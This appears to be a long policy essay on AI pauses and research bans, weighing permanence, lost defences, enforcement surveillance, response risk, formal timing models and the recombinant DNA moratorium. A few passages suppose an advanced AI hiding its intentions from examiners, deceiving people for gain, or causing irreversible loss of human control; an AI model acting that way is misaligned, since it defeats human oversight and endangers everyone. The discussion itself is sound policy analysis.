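Calls for a temporary pause could lead to a lasting halt. Opponents of an indefinite AI pause have described three ways this could happen. Governments might openly write a lasting halt into law, as many have done with human cloning. They might introduce a short pause and keep extending it. Or they might stop development in practice through strict regulation, as in Crawford's example of nuclear power, where US capacity has barely changed since 1990. One opponent guessed in 2023 that there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Even that outcome would fall far short of permanent stagnation.

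Their main precedent for an extended pause comes from Germany. In March 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, Angela Merkel's government announced a three-month moratorium. It suspended a recent decision to let reactors run longer and took the oldest ones offline. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close every nuclear power plant by 2022, and the last three shut down in April 2023.

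The moratorium became permanent despite its end date, but it revived a policy that already had strong support. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had only postponed the closures in 2010. Germany also had substitutes for its nuclear plants, whereas companies and armed forces that want more capable AI might see no substitute for it. The example shows that a majority can turn a short halt into a lasting one, but it is weak evidence that halts tend to last by default.

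Opponents expect some people to support an AI pause for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, such as fear of losing their jobs or dislike of change. Progress in safety research would give those people no reason to end it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and favours a pause, sees strong public feeling as an opportunity. He told the DealBook Summit in November 2026 that the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians could now discuss a pause openly (Constantin, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, 2026). That feeling could help start a pause but also make it harder to lift.

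More fundamentally, nobody may ever be able to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, because it might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. If governments demanded strict proof that it was not doing so, opponents doubt that developers could provide it within decades, or perhaps even centuries.

Ending the pause could also become more frightening the longer it lasted. Chips would keep improving while developers could not use them for large training runs. Once the pause ended, developers could suddenly build much more capable systems, an effect known as a compute overhang. Governments that foresaw this jump might prefer to extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger.

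Supporters of a pause can answer by including an exit condition that researchers could realistically meet. Regulators approve aircraft and medicines on strong evidence, without requiring proof that nothing will go wrong. They could likewise approve particular AI systems as evidence came in, and raise the limit on the size of training runs in steps so that developers used up the overhang gradually. Any such condition would accept some remaining risk, since a ban that could be lifted only at zero risk would be permanent in practice, even if it were called conditional.

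If nobody can tell whether a powerful AI system is hiding its intentions, a pause might never end, but ending it would be dangerous too. Opponents who object that safety may never be proven therefore need a separate argument that AI will probably be safe without proof. In 2023, some cited GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, because it seemed to understand ordinary morality about as well as an adult. That was evidence that an AI system could learn what people value, but much weaker evidence that a far more capable system would act on those values when it could gain by deceiving people.

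The risk that a pause becomes permanent is not a reason to narrow it. A narrow ban with an impossible exit condition would last as long as a broad one, although it would prevent fewer benefits.

### Losing defences against other dangers

A ban can remove protection against other dangers, as Crawford and Stich both argued. For example, a ban on all research with pathogens would stop work on vaccines as well as experiments that make viruses more dangerous. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues against Bostrom that some technologies change the risks posed by others, and that dangerous inventions have various possible antidotes besides surveillance. A ban might prevent people from discovering those antidotes.

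Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about *The Precipice*, described state risks as dangers to deal with as fast as possible and transition risks as ones to manage as sustainably as possible. A halt that gives people time to prepare for superintelligence may leave them exposed for longer to state risks that advanced AI would have reduced, such as pandemics or nuclear war.

Suppose that a halt lowers the risk of extinction from AI by five percentage points, but each year it lasts adds a 0.01 per cent risk of extinction from dangers that the research would have removed. The halt then reduces the total risk of extinction if it lasts less than about 500 years. If the added risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the limit is about 50 years. The yearly figure is probably small, since even a terrible pandemic would be unlikely to kill everyone. But under a permanent ban the added risk would keep accumulating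 until people found another way to remove those dangers.

A narrower ban can avoid much of this harm. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. If the protective ones arrive first, people may be ready for the dangerous ones. He would promote better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better detection of secret weapons programmes, but would hesitate to speed up the development of DNA synthesis machines, which could make it easier to build a pathogen. He concedes that this approach would not be enough if a technology remained much easier to use for destruction than to defend against.

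Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably tell, years or decades in advance, which inventions will be dangerous. They also question why governments would find it easier to adjust the speed of many connected technologies than to ban some. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes a partial remedy, a map of possible technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. A good map would let governments keep bans narrow, but until they have one, they must choose between a broad ban that blocks useful defences and a narrow one that may miss the danger.

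Hendrycks tries to draw that boundary for AI. According to Constantin, Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Companies could keep selling access to existing models. They could also use the pause to make those models more reliable and secure, and to help repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

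Under such a pause, people would keep the defences that current AI provides and lose only those that need more capable general models. Hendrycks thinks the medical loss would be modest, because most leading AI companies, though not Google, assign few people to healthcare. But this leaves out hospitals and drug companies, which can also use general models in their own research. If the next general model would be much better at designing vaccines than any specialised system, the pause's exceptions would not make up for its absence.

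The loss of defences is mainly an argument against a broad ban, because the loss depends on which research the ban stops. It is also an argument against a permanent ban, since the loss grows each year and nobody can predict which defences people will need in a century.

### Surveillance and the cost of enforcement

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or a mixture of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that discovers it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely, as long as states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts or cooperate to prevent disasters.

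Bostrom counts an event as "devastation" if it kills 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global economic output by more than half for over a decade, a threshold that *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* also quotes. His case for drastic enforcement therefore does not depend on giving extinction a special status.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, almost anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials. A few people in a million might be willing to use one, which would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities. Reducing their number would do little good unless it fell almost to zero. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would lower the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent.

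Bostrom imagines a state that requires everyone to wear a "freedom tag", a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts officials to suspicious behaviour, and they can then question the wearer or send the police. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could watch everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of global output. He also considers building the system early and leaving most of its powers unused, because it would take many years to build and a new danger might give only days of warning. He admits that even a dormant system could make oppression more likely, and he does not say whether, overall, the protection is worth the danger.

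Bostrom discusses this surveillance as a way to let research continue, since he thinks trying to halt all research would be hopeless. The tags would mostly catch people preparing to use a dangerous invention. A research ban would need comparable surveillance only if small groups could do the forbidden work with ordinary equipment. If the work requires a rare machine or an expensive laboratory, inspectors can monitor those facilities without monitoring everyone else.

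At the DealBook Summit, Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected to Hendrycks's proposal, saying that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". That seems exaggerated for the current proposal, since governments would have to watch only the few companies capable of the largest training runs, and treaty proposals include ways of checking on them. The objection becomes stronger if the pause lasts long enough for training to become cheap.

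The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $60 million in ten years. Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given result. For computer vision, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that this amount halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty. If both trends held for general AI for ten years, the cost of the billion-dollar run would fall to about $6,000. A ban would probably slow both trends, and progress in computer vision may be a poor guide to other systems. But even a much slower decline would eventually let small groups afford forbidden training.

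Governments could respond by restricting the manufacture of chips. Opponents of a long pause calculate that even if this made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress in hardware could cancel the increase in about a decade. To slow improvements in methods, governments would have to stop small experiments and the publication of ideas, which most democracies protect as free speech. A ban that at first covers only a few enormous training runs may therefore have to become broader to last, and could turn into a ban on much of computer science.

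A ban would also be hard to enforce between countries. Most governments would gain from eliminating tax havens, but they have failed to do so because any one country can profit by offering lower taxes. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. Bostrom thinks dangers of this kind require global institutions that can compel every state to comply. He adds that, in theory, a dominant superpower could also impose the necessary controls on everyone else.

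He acknowledges that a world government could fall under the control of a destructive ideology or interest group and then prevent any alternative from emerging. If that regime lasted, it could itself be an existential catastrophe, with or without further technological progress. The need for enforcement therefore counts most strongly against permanent bans, but it also counts against broad ones, because officials would have to watch more people and more kinds of work.

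### When the response causes the harm

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against a risk will themselves cause serious harm. Climate scientists already include it in their assessments. Cremer and Kemp call its political form the "Stomp Reflex", the tendency of governments to use emergencies to expand their power. They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of the country's present surveillance network is based on that law. Emergency powers often outlast the emergency, and a threat of extinction could justify the most extreme ones.

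Cremer and Kemp's closest precedent is nuclear war. The need to respond quickly to a Soviet attack became the justification for letting the US president order a nuclear strike alone. Fear of nuclear weapons also led to much greater government secrecy. They conclude that these changes made the United States less democratic without necessarily making it safer. They also cite research on natural disasters that found more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments may use more emergency powers in places that are already coping badly.

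Even so, Cremer and Kemp criticise specialists in existential risk for dismissing bans and moratoria as infeasible while recommending the development of powerful technologies that could themselves be dangerous. They point to the 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have discouraged further research without mass surveillance. They also observe that the groups that control surveillance systems, including armed forces, large technology companies and powerful states, often create the dangers. These groups could enforce an AI ban on everyone else while exempting themselves.

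Response risk therefore depends less on a ban's scope or length than on the powers governments need to enforce it. A short ban on all AI research might require many more new powers than a permanent ban on a rare type of laboratory experiment. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to deliberate on such measures before governments adopt them. That could help prevent abuses of power, but it would not stop a democratic majority from extending a ban indefinitely, as Germany's parliament did with the closure of nuclear plants.

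### Whether people could reverse a ban

Sunstein contrasts a halt, which people can lift, with extinction, which they cannot undo. This also answers the stagnation argument, because Bostrom counts stagnation as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. Humanity could still reach technological maturity after a 200-year halt, even if the halt had been a serious mistake.

The reply is weaker if the means of enforcement make the ban irreversible. A world government might be able to suppress anyone who wanted to end the ban. Over several centuries, people might also come to see a lack of technological progress as natural and desirable. Opponents of an indefinite AI pause who raise this possibility do not think it very likely, and it is hard to reconcile with their claim that countries would have strong incentives to cheat. If a ban is nearly impossible to sustain, it is unlikely to cause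 permanent stagnation. Strong incentives to cheat and permanent stagnation could occur together only if governments created an exceptionally strong system of control that lasted for centuries.

The possibility that a permanent ban could be a catastrophe deserves some weight, but it does not automatically cancel the risk of extinction. Suppose a halt has a 2 per cent chance of creating a permanent regime that destroys half the value of humanity's future. The expected loss is 1 per cent of that value, so on this measure the halt is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, leaving aside its other drawbacks. Someone who thinks AI poses a large risk that research can reduce would therefore accept the halt, but someone who thinks the risk is tiny would not.

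The rules for ending a ban can make permanent stagnation less likely, but they may end the ban too early or too late. If a ban expires unless governments vote to renew it, inertia cannot keep it in force, but a deadlocked vote could end it while the danger remains. If it continues until governments vote to lift it, a deadlock keeps the protection in place but could prolong the ban long after research has become safe. The risk of extinction is a reason to prefer the second rule, provided that governments remain free to change their minds.

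## What formal models say about scope, duration and the size of the harm

A ban is worth imposing if it prevents more harm than it causes. A very simple model measures both in lives:

value of a ban = (share of the risk it removes × probability of the harm × deaths if the harm occurs) − cost of the ban

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field of research has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A narrow ban would remove 60 per cent of that risk, but delayed medicines and other lost benefits would do harm equal to the loss of 10,000 lives. A broad, lasting ban would remove 90 per cent of the risk, but the harm would equal the loss of 5 million lives.

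| Disaster, at a probability of 5% | Value of the narrow ban | Value of the broad ban |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 1 million people | +20,000 lives | −4.96 million lives |
| Kills 8 billion people | +240 million lives | +355 million lives |
| Kills 8 billion people, and evasion cuts the broad ban's share to 55% | +240 million lives | +215 million lives |

If the disaster would kill 1 million people, the research causes 50,000 expected deaths. The narrow ban prevents 30,000 of them, three times as many as it causes, while the broad ban causes over 100 times as many deaths as it prevents. If the disaster would kill everyone, the research causes 400 million expected deaths. The broad ban prevents 120 million more of them than the narrow one does, and causes about 5 million more deaths.

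Probability still matters when the harm is extinction, because a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to only eight expected deaths. The broad ban is better above a probability of about 0.21 per cent. Below that the narrow ban is better, and below about one in 480,000 neither ban is worth imposing.

In the last row, researchers evade the broad ban, perhaps by moving to countries that have not adopted it. The broad ban still saves far more lives than are lost because of it, but the narrow ban saves more. Given these losses, the broad ban has to remove more than about 61 per cent of the risk to be better. If it removes no more risk than the narrow ban, the extra breadth is not justified, however large the harm.

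Similar arithmetic applies to duration. Suppose the broad ban lasts ten years and leads to 500,000 deaths a year. With 8 billion lives at stake, an eleventh year is worthwhile if it removes at least another 1/800 of the original risk. If only 1 million lives are at stake, even a one-year ban is too long, because removing the whole risk would save an expected 50,000 lives, fewer than the ban would take in that year.

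The model counts only people alive now. Counting future generations, as Parfit did, would lower the probability at which the broad ban becomes better, but it would also make a ban more harmful if it left those generations permanently poorer. The model also takes the share of risk removed as given, whereas most published models are attempts to explain how that share changes over time.

### Risks that recur and risks that come once

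The distinction between state risks, which recur, and transition risks, which come once, comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom called the second kind step risks, and Ord later called them transition risks, according to Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021).

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines both risks in an equation for AI. The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

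hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

State hazard comes from operating the current system, and step hazard comes from building a more capable one. Each increase of about 0.69 in *S*, the stock of safety knowledge, halves the total hazard. If developers build half as fast, they face half the step hazard each month for twice as many months, plus extra months of state hazard. During a complete halt the step hazard is zero, but developers must still take the same steps if they resume building.

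Suppose an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone when its developers switch it on. After a ten-year halt in which nobody learned how to make it safer, the chance would still be 10 per cent. If researchers halved the danger every five years during the halt, the chance would fall to 2.5 per cent. A permanent ban would avoid this risk altogether, because nobody would ever switch the system on.

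Waiting is risky, though, if other dangers could end humanity in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a rule that Binder derived for this case. Under the rule, people who want humanity to survive should keep waiting while each year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. This assumes that a successful launch would end those other risks.

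For example, suppose superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction if developers launched it today, safety work cuts that chance by a tenth each year, and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Under Binder's rule, people should wait 29 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent. If the other dangers were ten times greater, the wait would be only eight years and the risk at launch would be almost 9 per cent. If they were ten times smaller, the wait would be about 51 years. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity.

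A commenter on *On extinction risk over time and AI* argues for a long halt. The commenter thinks successful AI could bring lasting safety, so it is not just one more risk in an endless series. But the commenter also considers the risk of literal extinction from anything else vanishingly small for the foreseeable future, so the world could wait many decades, provided people worked hard on alignment meanwhile.

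### Stopping all technological development

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether slower progress makes humanity safer. They start with a model in which the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the current level of technology. If progress stops at a level where the risk is above zero, catastrophe eventually becomes certain because the risk recurs every year. If the risk would fall towards zero at more advanced levels, faster progress improves the chance of survival because people spend less time at each dangerous level.

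Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to hope that technology will eventually become safe. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then rise at first and later fall, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve after similar claims about pollution. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough as people get richer.

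In their illustrative simulation, the risk of a human-caused existential catastrophe is currently about 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for ever, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

By a rough calculation from the same numbers, halting all technology for ten years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would lower the chance of long-term survival from 65 per cent to a little over 64 per cent. Stagnation makes catastrophe certain only if it lasts for ever, and a ten-year halt would more than make up for the lost chance of survival if it removed even a few percentage points of transition risk.

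The result also assumes that all technologies speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while protective tools keep to their original schedule, and the chance of survival falls to zero. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. Their model is therefore an argument against halting all progress, but not against a narrow ban on one dangerous technology.

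The formal models support a less definite conclusion when the risk comes from developing new technology, as a transition risk does. If the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way, the pace of development doesn't change the total risk. If a faster pace makes each experiment more dangerous, slowing down reduces the total risk. If risk came only from development, stopping development completely would be safest.

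In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, took this to mean that pausing never reduces danger when danger already exists. But the commentary also quotes the two economists as saying that faster growth increases transition risk when the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. Even if the best growth rate for technology as a whole is positive, the best rate for one part of it could be zero for a time.

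### Brief and lasting reductions in risk

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that humanity's potentially long future doesn't necessarily make reducing existential risk enormously valuable. If the risk stays high in every later century, humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this one, so avoiding one catastrophe saves much less of the future than Parfit supposed.

Suppose every century has the same value and carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive four more centuries on average. If a temporary measure halves the risk in this century only, the average rises to 4.5. If a permanent measure halves the risk in every century, it rises to nine. So when the risk is high and recurring, a lasting restriction can be worth much more than a brief one, though people would also have to live with its drawbacks in every century.

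The value of avoiding a transition risk also depends on how dangerous later centuries are. Suppose this century brings a one-off 10 per cent risk of extinction from AI and no other danger. Removing that risk adds half a century to humanity's expected future if every later century carries a 20 per cent risk, but 100 centuries if each carries a risk of only 0.1 per cent. People who appeal to the distant future to justify a halt with serious drawbacks therefore need to believe that the world will become much safer afterwards.

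This belief is known as the time of perils hypothesis. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, an account of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model treated consumption as the source of the danger, when the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Richer people might choose to consume less without making those technologies any safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model avoids this objection. In it, better technology raises the risk directly, but people can spend enough on safety to lower it again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, rather than show, that this is possible for every dangerous technology.

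Thorstad's argument doesn't make the deaths of the eight billion people alive now any less bad for them, however dangerous the following centuries would have been. It weakens the case for accepting enormous sacrifices for the sake of distant generations, but it doesn't change the simple calculation at the start of this section.

### Economic growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop it. In his basic model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year. As Bostrom notes, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

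Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes people 10 per cent richer each year and has a 1 per cent annual chance of killing everyone, and that people value a year of life at six times what they currently consume in a year. If every 10 per cent increase in consumption is equally valuable to them, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People then have a two-in-three chance of surviving and becoming about 55 times richer, and a one-in-three chance of dying out. If each further 10 per cent increase is worth less than the last, as many economists assume, the planner may stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent.

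A small change in probability has an equally large effect. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the planner never starts the AI under either assumption. The number of people at risk does not change the answer, because a population twice as large would suffer twice as many deaths but also receive twice the gains. The size of the harm matters in this kind of model only when the people at risk greatly outnumber those who benefit.

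Bostrom notes that the planner will accept a much larger total risk of extinction if AI also reduces deaths from disease. Medical benefits can affect this decision more than wealth does, because someone who is already rich gains little from more consumption, while an extra year of healthy life may be as valuable as the year before it.

The halt in Jones's basic model is permanent because the AI stays equally dangerous however long people wait. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) adds the possibility that people make progress on safety during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had sometimes caused it to miss the best policy. In the corrected results, a pause of some length is worthwhile in cases where the original results had not shown this.

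In later work, Jones considered how much people should spend to reduce the risk. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death would be worth over $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Concern for their own lives could therefore justify a large sacrifice, even if people gave no weight to future generations. But they would still need a measure that removed the risk.

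### When to launch superintelligence

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that after a successful launch, new medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they would live about another 1,400 years on average. A launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

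That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safety research, the best launch date depends on how fast the research reduces the danger. The table gives some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The columns with discounting reduce the weight of later years of life by 3 per cent for each year of delay.

| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Wait if the initial risk is 20% | The same, with discounting | Wait if the initial risk is 80% | The same, with discounting |
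|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | Never launch |
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow but still useful. Fast research makes a long wait unnecessary, and people gain little by waiting if the research achieves almost nothing. Discounting matters most when progress is slow, because it reduces the value of the centuries of life that superintelligence might bring. Discounting at 3 per cent lowers the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent.

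With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's answer is to wait eight months, whereas Binder's rule gave 29 years. They differ because Binder's example counts a 0.1 per cent annual risk of human extinction from other causes as the danger of waiting, while Bostrom counts everyone's ordinary risk of death, which he sets at 2.5 per cent a year. People who use Bostrom's measure would launch at a risk of about 19 per cent, because waiting longer would lose them more years of life than it saved.

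Bostrom's model gives no special weight to extinction. He notes that the probability of catastrophe could be replaced by the expected share of the population that would die. The certain death of half of humanity then counts the same as a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies, although Parfit would consider the chance of extinction far worse. Bostrom's 2003 essay supported far longer delays, mainly because it counted future generations and the model does not.

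One critic read the paper as a defence of killing 97 per cent of people to extend the lives of the other 3 per cent. Bostrom replied that the figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. His more detailed models account for people's reluctance to risk the life they already have, which lengthens some of the waits. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless called the paper's position accelerationist and, in present circumstances, abhorrent.

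Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In versions of his model with this assumption, it is often best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years. If developers cannot safely contain the system while they study it, an earlier pause would be better.

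Bostrom warns that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it mattered. A pause that exempted national security could shift AI work towards armed forces, with less public oversight. The models leave out these effects, which depend on how governments carry out the pause.

### The value of waiting for knowledge

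In 1974, three decades before Sunstein argued for keeping options open, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized the idea. They studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land that could not be restored. They showed that people who expect to learn more should insist on a larger expected benefit before making an irreversible choice than a simple comparison of expected values would require, even if they are not risk-averse. Economists call the extra value of waiting "option value".

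Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and bringing benefits worth 100, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Waiting reduces the benefits to 90. The table compares three choices across disasters of different sizes, again with invented numbers.

| Loss if there is a disaster | Launch now | Wait and find out whether it is safe | Wait but learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
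| 50 | 85 | 81 | 76 |
| 500 | 40 | 81 | 31 |
| 5,000 | −410 | 81 | 0 |

When the possible loss is 50, people do best by launching at once. When it is 500, they do much better by waiting if they will learn whether the technology is safe, because they can then cancel a dangerous launch. If they will learn nothing, waiting is worse than launching now. When the loss is 5,000, they should not launch unless they learn more, however long they wait. The zero in the last cell means giving up the technology.

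A larger possible harm therefore strengthens the case for waiting, but a temporary ban is worthwhile only if it brings knowledge. If it brings none, a large enough harm supports never going ahead. Waiting also loses its option value if nobody will act on what they learn, for instance because companies have promised investors a launch date.

One model in Bostrom's paper covers an AI system whose risk is unknown at first. Researchers run a new test each time they have cut that risk by another 20 per cent. A system with a 60 per cent risk has a 60 per cent chance of failing its test. The tests are good at identifying terrible systems but can hardly distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Even so, people do better if they launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures than if they follow any fixed launch date.

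This supports a conditional ban over one with a fixed end date, if the condition depends on informative evidence. Gan cites a related result from Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who study a regulator that does not know how people will learn about a technology's dangers. They find that a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee.

### Fixing the date or fixing the risk

Gan applies these ideas to the final stage of AI development. In his scenario, this stage begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the stage lasts 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. Gan uses these figures, which are judgments by the AI Futures Project, to illustrate the model. He notes that median estimates of catastrophe in surveys of AI researchers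 are much lower.

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. The AI Futures Project thought that a strict safety regime could lower it from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to reach 40 per cent, each month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3 per cent of all later danger. The 40 per cent is therefore an assumption of the model and provides no evidence that a pause would work.

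If developers also moved the computing power they had been using to improve AI into safety research during the pause, then resumed their original path a year late, the risk would fall to 15 per cent. In an even stricter plan, they would put all their computing power into safety for a year. Their supply of chips would have grown by then, so they could develop AI at the original speed with a smaller share of the chips and keep most of the rest on safety. That would leave a risk of 2 per cent, or 8 per cent if safety research were about 30 per cent less productive than Gan estimates. In the latter case, customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years.

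Slowing AI development can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In one of Gan's examples, limits on computing power stretch the 18 months of development to 30. With useless safety research, this raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with dangerous systems. At the usual level of safety research, a pause reduces the risk if it starts in the first 15 months but increases it if it starts after about month 16, when the system is already very dangerous to operate and little of its development remains. Even if later systems make safety research three times as productive, an early pause remains better than a later one unless much of what researchers learn from early systems also becomes useless for later ones.

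In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if it produces no safety knowledge, because developers then have more powerful computers and get through the most dangerous stages faster. This contradicts the usual worry about a compute overhang, but only because Gan assumes that a faster step is no more dangerous than a slow one. If developers make more mistakes when they hurry, or society has less time to adapt, the pause could raise the risk instead.

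If a government sets the length of a pause in advance, much like a ban with an end date, the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. If it instead sets a limit on monthly risk, which is more like a conditional ban, the length of the delay depends on the research. In Gan's scenario, developers can meet such a limit with a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as he estimates. They need 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

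Gan's equation also gives a rough estimate of how much longer a halt should last when the harm is greater. Suppose people accept a certain probability of a disaster that would kill 1 million people, and demand a probability 8,000 times lower for one that would kill 8 billion. They then need to halve the risk about 13 more times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at Gan's estimate of productivity, so the greater harm adds about 38 months to the halt. At a quarter of that productivity, it adds almost 13 years. This assumes that every halving takes equally long, but if researchers solve the easiest problems first, as Bostrom expects, the last few halvings could take far longer.

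A single country might not be able to wait that long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that pauses while a rival six months behind keeps going. The leader can pause for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it, and this hardly changes if the final stage of AI development takes twice as long. That figure comes mostly from the assumption that the rival needs about a year to catch up. Any similar assumption would still limit how long one country can pause alone, so a halt of several years would need the rival to stop as well.

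## Research halts where the feared harm fell short of extinction

Governments and scientists have halted research over dangers far smaller than extinction, but the deadliest research has not faced the heaviest restrictions. Work that might start a pandemic has stopped for a year or for three years at a time, while many countries permanently ban the cloning of babies, which could physically harm only the children born that way and the women who carried them. The length of a halt has depended more on whether researchers could answer the objection with evidence or safety rules than on the level of risk.

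### Recombinant DNA

In June 1971 Robert Pollack, who was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, heard about an experiment that Paul Berg's group at Stanford was planning. The group wanted to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack worried that the result might give people cancer. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that he helped draft a warning to *Science* and *Nature* but never sent it. Berg postponed the experiment anyway.

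Three years later, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain lacked. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories feared that altered *E. coli* would pass the new genes to other bacteria, which might then spread among people, animals and plants. They were less worried about joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and asked only that scientists weigh plans for such experiments carefully.

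Those who called for the pause acknowledged that they had no evidence that any of this work was harmful. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition would let research resume even if scientists still didn't know how dangerous the molecules were.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They still had little data on the hazards, but they had realised that they could breed bacteria that barely survive outside a laboratory. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) expected such strains to make the experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They recommended that most of the work resume, with containment that matched the estimated risk.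 The four levels of containment ranged from ordinary hospital laboratory rules, such as not eating or smoking, to working behind air locks and showering on the way out.

The Asilomar conference refined the ban and only partially lifted it, according to *Trust in Science*. Researchers could now work with animal virus DNA in moderately secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria. They were still to put off cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

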